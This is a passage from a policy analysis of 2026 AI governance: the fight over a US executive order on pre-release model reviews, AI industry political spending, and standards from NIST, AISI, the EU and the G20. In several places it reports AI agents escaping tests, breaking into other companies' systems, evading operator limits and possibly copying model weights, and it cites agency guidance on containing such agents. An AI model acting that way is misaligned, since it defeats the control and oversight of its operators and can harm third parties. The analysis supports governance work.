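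- **Growth and investment:** governments will regulate least where AI companies bring, or might bring, the most jobs and tax revenue.
- **Lobbying and campaign money:** rules will follow the wishes of the companies that spend the most.
- **Voters' opinion:** governments will do what most voters want, especially before an election.
- **Blame:** officials will act soon after an incident, or when they expect one, and in ways that people notice.

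All five incentives influenced AI policy in Washington in May 2026, when Trump refused to sign an AI order that his staff had written.

### The order Trump refused to sign

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street's chief executives. Fortune (2026) reported that they warned the bankers about the model's risks. Officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

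Trump's advisers fell into three camps, according to a Politico report cited by IAPP. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until late March, wanted to leave innovation alone. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, favoured a voluntary first look.

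The industry was divided too. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the draft, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Other companies wanted to shorten the 90-day period to 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

Early in the week of the planned signing, officials briefed Sacks, who said he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window. Late on Wednesday 20 May he began to raise objections, and the next morning he phoned Trump without telling White House staff. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in.

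According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays a Washington Post report, Sacks said that companies would feel forced to seek clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could delay even small updates, and that a later president could turn the system against the industry. Officials replied that the order did not cover small updates and would not bind a later president. That last reply is only partly convincing. A later president could write a stricter order without this one, but a working programme and companies already used to handing over their models would make that easier.

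Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He also said AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (TAG24, *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026), so he may have needed little persuading from Sacks.

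Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Kahn and Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order. Musk called this false and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The evidence about Sacks is firmer, because Politico's account of his call came from a senior White House official.

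WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever while their models grew more powerful. Trump approved a new version on 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined remotely, because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. He signed it privately the next day.

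Apart from the shorter window, the only notable change BGR found was that agencies now had to consult the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, who was Vance's counsel before he joined BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had also secured voluntary testing while others pushed for mandatory testing. But the May draft was already voluntary, so at most he preserved a concession the drafters had made before he called.

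One well-connected investor thus delayed the order by 12 days and probably helped to shorten the review by 60 days. After the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a government with no settled process would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived. The order did not prevent this. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in a single afternoon.

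### Rivalry and growth

In May, both sides of the debate over reviews cited rivalry with China. Sacks said that reviews would slow American companies and help China catch up, while some officials said that without reviews China could use newly released American models to attack the United States. Hegseth wanted tighter limits, also because of foreign adversaries. The rivalry therefore explains why American officials talk so much about China, but we can't predict from it which policy they will choose.

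Rivalry predicts what governments will not sign better than it explains their other decisions. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on its developers, and neither signed the Call for Control. But rivalry doesn't explain why China keeps chatbots off the market until they pass tests of their content, which must slow its companies down, or why Bessent wanted to discuss a shared framework for advanced AI with China. According to WIRED's source, those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy.

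The incentive to protect growth is strong in the United States because so much money already depends on AI. In November 2025 Sacks warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession, as Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). The same incentive is also consistent with the British government's long delay of its promised AI bill while it courted investors.

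California is an exception. It has more to lose than any other state if AI companies leave, but it was the first to pass a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Concern for growth still helps explain which law it passed, since Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill a year before he signed this one. India is the opposite exception. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, but its government prefers light rules, perhaps because its ministers hope to attract or build an AI industry.

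### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies used to spend fairly little on politics. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns.

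Two networks of political committees did most of the spending specifically on AI policy. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of federal rules to replace state laws, while Public First wants stricter regulation. The table's totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the figure for Anthropic's share comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

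| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; the Brockmans | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary in New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

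Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent, but these rates are weak evidence of which network's money worked better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its support. Both networks also spent most of their money in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

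The New York primary is the best-known case. Bores had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39, though committees that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains that the money's effect is hard to isolate because Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

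Leading the Future's riskier general-election bets mostly failed. Its network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected.

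Political spending is probably more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to stop it. A political committee that gains allies in safe seats may not change who sits in Congress, but it can still block laws it opposes.

Companies want different things, which is a more basic problem for the prediction that rules follow their wishes. Even OpenAI's position is hard to determine. According to Semafor, the company supported the May order and was promoting state regulation with the White House's approval, while its president paid for a campaign to replace state laws with lighter federal ones.

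### People who move between office and industry

Sacks kept his influence after giving up his post. He returned to private investing in March, attended briefings on the order in May, and joined the meeting that approved it in June. Conservative critics had complained about his position earlier. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's main AI adviser was "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests did not match those of Trump's voters.

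Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister, also moved into industry by taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, but he intended to keep his public post at ARIA. Writing for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed to this. She also asked whether a conflict of interest could ever be too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions.

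These moves do not all favour the same policy. Sacks opposes regulation, but Clifford's new employer pays for campaigns in favour of it. Collin Burns left Anthropic to lead the American testing centre, and the White House removed him within four days. Knowing a person's former or future employer helps somewhat in predicting which company's arguments he will find persuasive, but not whether he will want more rules.

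### What voters want

American voters say they want rules for AI. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress in AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). The result is more credible because the question included this tradeoff. However, the question also combined safety with data security, so someone who only wanted to protect their medical records could have agreed.

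The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, published a poll of Republican voters the day after Trump cancelled the signing. It found that 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The second question was somewhat leading, since few people would let a company release something just described to them as a threat to the country. Still, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that week asking for much the same thing.

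How much voters care is harder to establish. In exit polling from November 2026, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But HR NEWS wrote, days before the election, that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, because a voter may consider AI a major factor but rank it below several others, and the exit poll also counted people angry about a data centre near their home.

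Opposition to data centres was the AI issue that most visibly won votes. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and Democrats who campaigned against them won in Texas and Ohio. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had not resonated at all where it needed to. Extinction also came up. For example, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to accuse technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning of extinction, but the issue does not seem to have decided any race.

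Voter opinion does not explain Trump's decision in May, less than six months before an election, to cancel a mild version of something most of his own voters apparently wanted. It may explain some of what happened after the election. Within three weeks of the vote, Representative Lori Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, and Trump began to talk about guardrails. But each had other reasons, since Trahan's party had just won the House and Trump had just met Xi.

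### Blame after an incident

Of the five incentives, avoiding blame best explains when politicians and officials act. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two congressmen introduced a bill to let officials shut down AI systems. Burnham announced his AI committee within about a week of a cyberattack on a government department. Bessent and Powell acted before anyone had used Mythos against a bank, presumably because they could foresee the questions they would face after an attack.

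This incentive favours quick, visible action, whether or not it is effective. For example, Trump presented the White House Accord as companies agreeing to police themselves, according to the Scripps News headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If one company's agent later shuts down a hospital, the president can say that the company broke its word.

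But EU and California lawmakers wrote their main rules on frontier models before the incidents of 2026, when nobody was blaming them. Fear of blame should also make officials avoid written warnings, which prove that they knew of the risk. Yet Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, which will embarrass him if he does little and something goes wrong.

### The suspicion that companies promote extinction risk

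Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and may bring rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic's spending gives this suspicion some support, because a company that markets itself as careful would gain if the law required every company to be careful.

However, if warnings of extinction were a reliable way to win favourable rules, we would expect more of the industry to pay for them. Most of the money on record went to the other side. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, the Brockmans gave $50 million, and Meta set up its own committee partly to counter state regulation.

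The rules also fit poorly with the theory that large companies want regulation to keep out small competitors. Such companies would ask for duties that small competitors had to meet, but California's heavier duties fall only on large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers only for the very largest. A more plausible suspicion is that large companies want one national law that is weaker than the strictest state laws.

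Drawing attention to a model's dangers can also hurt its developer. After Anthropic described how dangerous Mythos was, the White House stopped it from giving more companies access, according to Kahn, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. The comparison is imperfect because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, but the company's warnings evidently did not spare it from restrictions.

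The fear of extinction from AI is much older than the companies that may exploit it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the notion of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself, to a 1966 publication by the mathematician I. J. Good.

### The suspicion that extinction distracts from present harms

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a version of this argument. They compared a Machine Intelligence Research Institute text warning of extinction with a manifesto by Andreessen and a statement by a research institute concerned with present harms. They argue that each outlook treats the future as more or less fixed, which narrows the policies people are willing to consider. Reading one text from each camp is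 a reasonable way to learn how the camps think, but it cannot show that any government neglected a present harm as a result.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

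The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary people can worry about only one kind of AI risk. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministries have limited staff and parliaments have limited time, and reading a few headlines doesn't test the effect of those limits.

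Government documents also show little sign of crowding out. Few of the American federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention AI pursuing its own goals. Britain did rule out work on bias at AISI in February 2025, but ministers replaced it with work on crime and national security.

American campaign money also went to politicians who work on both. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of a Colorado law aimed mainly at discrimination by AI systems. Public First's top beneficiaries included Representative Valerie Foushee, who promised after her victory to regulate chatbots.

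### What motives can tell us

Someone may have a financial reason to say that AI is dangerous and still be right, just as a company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Motives matter most when the only evidence is someone's word, as when a company describes a model that nobody else has tested. They matter much less once an outsider has repeated the test, as AISI did with Mythos.

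Nearly everyone in this debate has a motive for their position. Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, Sacks invests in technology, and AISI would struggle to justify its budget if AI turned out to be harmless. Dismissing claims because of motive would therefore rule out claims that AI is safe as well as claims that it is dangerous.

Incentives are more useful for predicting the details of a policy. Between 21 May and 2 June, the review window fell from 90 days to 30, though little new evidence about Mythos had appeared and nobody had found a way to test three times as fast. The number came from a bargain between officials who wanted to see models before release and companies that wanted to release them. Anyone who knew what each side wanted could have guessed a number between 14 and 90 days.

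The same reasoning suggests that in 2027 Congress will find it much easier to investigate AI companies than to make testing compulsory. Democrats will control both houses, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey has already joked about how many documents technology executives will have to produce. A law requiring testing would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The most likely thing to win that support is an accident serious enough to make senators fear blame more than the industry's money.

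## How the positions shape technical standards and international agreements

Unless Congress or Parliament makes testing compulsory, developers in the United States and Britain will mostly follow technical standards, which are agreed written specifications for how to do or measure something. Companies can usually ignore a new standard, but doing so often gets harder with time.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

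A committee or government agency drafts a standard. Companies adopt it because it saves them work or customers ask for it, and eventually a law, contract or court refers to it.

Publishing a safety policy was voluntary for AI companies in 2024 but is now a legal duty for large developers in California. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies for dealing with severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. By then, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 had both adopted the idea.

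SB 53 also requires those developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. A federal agency's recommendation can therefore influence what companies do under California law even if state legislators never voted on it, although a company may explain that it chose a different practice.

Courts can also give voluntary practices legal weight. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's booking system, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The judge will consider what a careful developer would have done. The hospital's lawyers could cite published practices that the developer ignored, even though no law required them.

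Governments can quietly spread their view of risk through technical standards by setting the drafters' mandate, choosing which dangers to measure, and influencing who sits on the committee. Legislators will find it easier to regulate dangers that have an agreed test.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the research, separates problems on which scientists disagree from those where experts agree on what to do but developers have not done it. A standard can help quickly with the second kind. Where scientists disagree, for instance about how to measure a model's tendency to evade control, a standard may have to stay vague or use a poor measure.

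### NIST's consortium and guidance

In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, set up an AI Safety Consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise it on measuring safety. Two years later, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Membership had grown from about 200 to about 280. NIST had not released records of the group's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety work the change displaced.

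The new mandate came from Trump's AI Action Plan, which recommended that the consortium develop ways of measuring AI that would "promote the development of AI". NIST announced six task groups, on:

- how to test AI systems;
- the science of measuring what they can do;
- the risks they pose and their effects on people;
- bias and other weaknesses in generative AI;
- standard documents that describe a model;
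- security against chemical and biological threats.

The American list therefore still includes bias, which British ministers removed from AISI's work. Only the last group deals specifically with a danger that could kill many people. The groups on testing and on risks could study loss of control, but their titles do not require it.

NIST said it would accept members with relevant technical abilities on a first-come, first-served basis. This rule makes it harder for officials to favor particular applicants, but a large developer can spare staff for committee work more easily than a small charity can.

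By October 2026 the consortium also had a Task Group 8, which works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This work began before the summer's break-ins, though they may have made it more urgent. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides dated 14 May, quotes the Action Plan's instruction to add AI to the government's existing incident response procedures.

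NIST's earlier guidance was mostly about subjects other than misuse. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NIST published the second draft of its guidelines on misuse, with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks. The emphasis on misuse therefore predates Trump's second term.

In March 2026, NIST (2026) issued a report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a review of existing research. The report mainly lists gaps and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance. In July, NIST started a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, which is test material it withholds so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

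Detailed guidance on loss of control came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. They define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) lists some of the agencies' examples of incidents, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

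The definition is broader than California's and would cover an agent that escaped from a test and read another company's files without hurting anyone. But it leaves out an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, because the agencies treat that action as instructed. Existing rules on cyberattacks may cover that case, though investigators may need time to work out which kind of incident occurred.

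NIST, the NSA and CISA advised developers to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They recommended giving agents only the access they need, watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, and sharing information about incidents and near-misses with NIST's testing centre and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

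The White House has also encouraged companies to write their own standards. In October, the White House and several developers released the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards a standard for self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

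In December, the six companies behind the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. If the companies let them, they could use that month to point out weaknesses in the drafts.

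### AISI's best practice

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the British government would work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk. AISI was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the paper as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

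This is a change of emphasis for the institute, which became known for testing nearly finished models. Testing a model shortly before release is too late if an agent can break into another company's computers during training.

AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to establish best practice with them, which could later inform formal standards. It has good reason to be modest, since it relies on developers for access. The British government took a similar approach before the Bletchley summit, when it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies and listed practices of its own in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

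On the day AISI published its paper, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near-misses, though many details were still undecided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bill's existing duties fall on hospitals and other potential victims, so the amendments would go further if they put such duties on AI developers.

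Parliament would then need to define a near-miss. The American agencies have already written a definition, and AISI could write another. Parliament could adopt either in British law, although the agencies and AISI describe their work as voluntary.

AISI was also expected to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Florida in December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 25 November, five days before Burnham announced this plan, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no such standards. The institute could build on a July meeting in Seoul, where it and its counterparts from other countries worked on best practice for evaluations. Their group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network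 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### European standards

The European Union gives some standards more legal force than the United States or Britain does. These are harmonised standards, which the European Commission has requested and officially recognised. If a company follows one, regulators applying the AI Act must presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show why it does not.

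In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. Their committees need consensus among national delegations, and legal ideas such as protecting fundamental rights are hard to turn into requirements an engineer can check. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow, and the EU later postponed them.

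That request did not cover frontier models, for which developers rely on the Code of Practice instead. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code. Under the AI Act, developers can use the Code only until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists. Standards committees would write the details of that standard, and companies supply many of the experts on these committees because they can afford to send them.

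Company engineers know a lot about how tests work in practice, so a technical standard they help write might be more usable than the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It might also give less attention to loss of control. The AI Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks in general, while the Code requires them always to assess loss of control.

### OpenAI's proposal on recursive self-improvement

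On 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that the United States lead an international effort to write safety standards for frontier AI, including AI that helps build its successors. According to NDTV Profit, the company said fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, and that nobody should pursue it unless they can do so safely and under meaningful human control. The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, how people should oversee automated research, and how serious an incident must be before a company reports it.

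The figures that AISI gave Burnham in November show why common measures would help. Anthropic reported the share of research tasks on which Claude does most of the work, while OpenAI reported how many hours of work its agents do for each researcher. A minister can see that both numbers are rising but can't tell from them which company is closer to automating its research.

A common scale for incidents would also help the United States and China, which have agreed to set up an incident channel but have not said publicly what would trigger an alert. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents in tests as well as in the real world. However, NDTV Profit does not list China among the countries in the existing networks that OpenAI wants to build on.

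OpenAI wants AI safety institutes around the world to set standards through the US centre, which has a small budget and no power over developers. The company said the standards would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release. Critics can fairly object that a developer is helping to write a test it would face no penalty for failing. But outsiders could hardly write a good test of automated research without the developers' data, and a government could later attach consequences to the result.

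### The Carolina Principles and the Manchester compact

G20 ministers agreed to the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said every G20 nation had endorsed them. The document lists 24 aims for emerging technologies in general and never mentions AI by name.

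The main idea is to have existing regulators govern new technology. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, planned to tell the meeting that policymakers should not treat every new technology as a "first-of-a-kind policy problem", according to GDN Online. This makes sense for much of AI, because a medicines regulator knows more than a new AI agency would about what can hurt patients, whether the danger comes from a drug or from software.

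Press reports overstated what the ministers agreed. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press other countries not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada would argue for balancing innovation with safety. After the meeting, Business Standard reported that the Principles called on countries to avoid creating such bodies. The adopted text contains no such call. Its closest passage calls on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while still allowing international discussions. Canada or the EU may have objected to stronger wording, but neither the text nor these reports explain its absence.

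The ministers also allowed for new rules on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". AI agents that evade their operators are a good candidate for such rules, since few countries have a regulator for them.

Burnham proposed a different kind of agreement on 30 November. His Manchester compact has four principles:

- people should stay in control of AI systems, and be able to spot problems and intervene;
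- developers should have to be transparent about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks;
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

He wants leaders to sign it at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Associated Press (2026) reported that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

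The two texts conflict most clearly over testing. G20 ministers recognised that "supervised environments carry lower risk" and should be considered for faster approval. They were probably thinking of trials of products such as drones or medical devices. But the Hugging Face break-in, less than two months earlier, had begun inside a supervised test, and AISI and the American agencies have since written guidance on the dangers of training and testing.

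They also differ on what makes a product safe. In a separate statement from the same meeting, the G20 ministers (2026) affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. Competition works well against a chatbot that gives bad answers, because its users leave, but it works badly when the victim is not a customer, as when one company's agent breaks into another's servers. Burnham's second and third principles are meant to address problems that customers can't see.

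A country could still accept both texts. Britain endorsed one and is proposing the other. A government could leave medical software to its health regulator and write new rules only for frontier developers, arguing that existing law does not cover loss of control. The Carolina Principles also favour standards that specify a result and let companies choose the method. A rule that no agent may leave its test network would meet that preference and also fit Burnham's first principle. Accepting both texts would become harder if the compact set up an international regulator or bound its members to common rules, because the Principles leave policy to each country.

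Nobody has settled what form the compact will take. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says that Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who persuaded rich countries to strengthen financial regulation when Britain last led the G20, after the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike Brown, Burnham is asking leaders to act before a costly disaster has happened.

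British officials have talked of a "coalition of the willing", which would let some countries go ahead without waiting for the rest. But the least willing countries may be the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, though he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China two months later. An agreement without those two countries could still set terms for companies that want to sell to its members.

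As of 4 December 2026, the G20 leaders were due to meet on 14 and 15 December (Volkov, 2026, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*). The plan was to present the Carolina Principles to them for formal adoption. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reported that Burnham would also outline his ideas at the summit, but the Politico report suggests that he will probably begin with private talks instead of a big public move.

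### Independent evaluation in each text

Most of these documents include independent evaluation, but some give it much more force than others. The table shows what each document provides, along with some earlier laws and agreements.

| Text | What it provides on independent evaluation | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | Nothing | Nobody |
| AISI's best-practice paper | No requirement; AISI disclaims any wish to mandate practices | Nobody |
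| OpenAI's proposal | Common evaluations, with no automatic review before release | Nobody |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers *should* work with independent auditors and evaluators, in The Vanguard USA's summary | Nobody |
| Call for Control | Companies *should* accept independent evaluation | Nobody |
| Manchester compact (proposed) | Independent experts *may* assess how companies manage risk | Undecided |
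| White House Accord | Companies *will* work with an external auditor or evaluator | Six companies, without legal force |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers *must* use independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Companies that sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers *must* have an annual audit from 2028 | Large developers, by law |

Whether a document uses "will," "must" or "should" is only a rough guide to what will happen. The Accord uses "will" and sets a deadline in December 2026, but has no penalty for missing it. The "must" in the EU Code applies only to companies that chose to sign. The "should" in the American practices could matter a great deal if a judge used those practices to decide whether a developer had been careless.

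The texts also differ on what an evaluator should examine. Under the EU Code, outsiders help assess the model itself. Under the White House Accord, auditors check the company's controls. Auditors in the NIST document check how well the company contains and monitors its agents, and Burnham's experts would assess how it manages risk. A company could pass the last three checks without any outsider having tested whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

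Voluntary texts can still, in combination, weaken a developer's legal defence. On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development drafted by the non-profit Ditchley Foundation. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Their promises include accepting "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reported that the drafters did not design the principles to shape regulation. But NIST has warned that agents will often find gaps in their controls, so a developer whose agent escaped would have trouble telling a court that nobody could have foreseen the escape.
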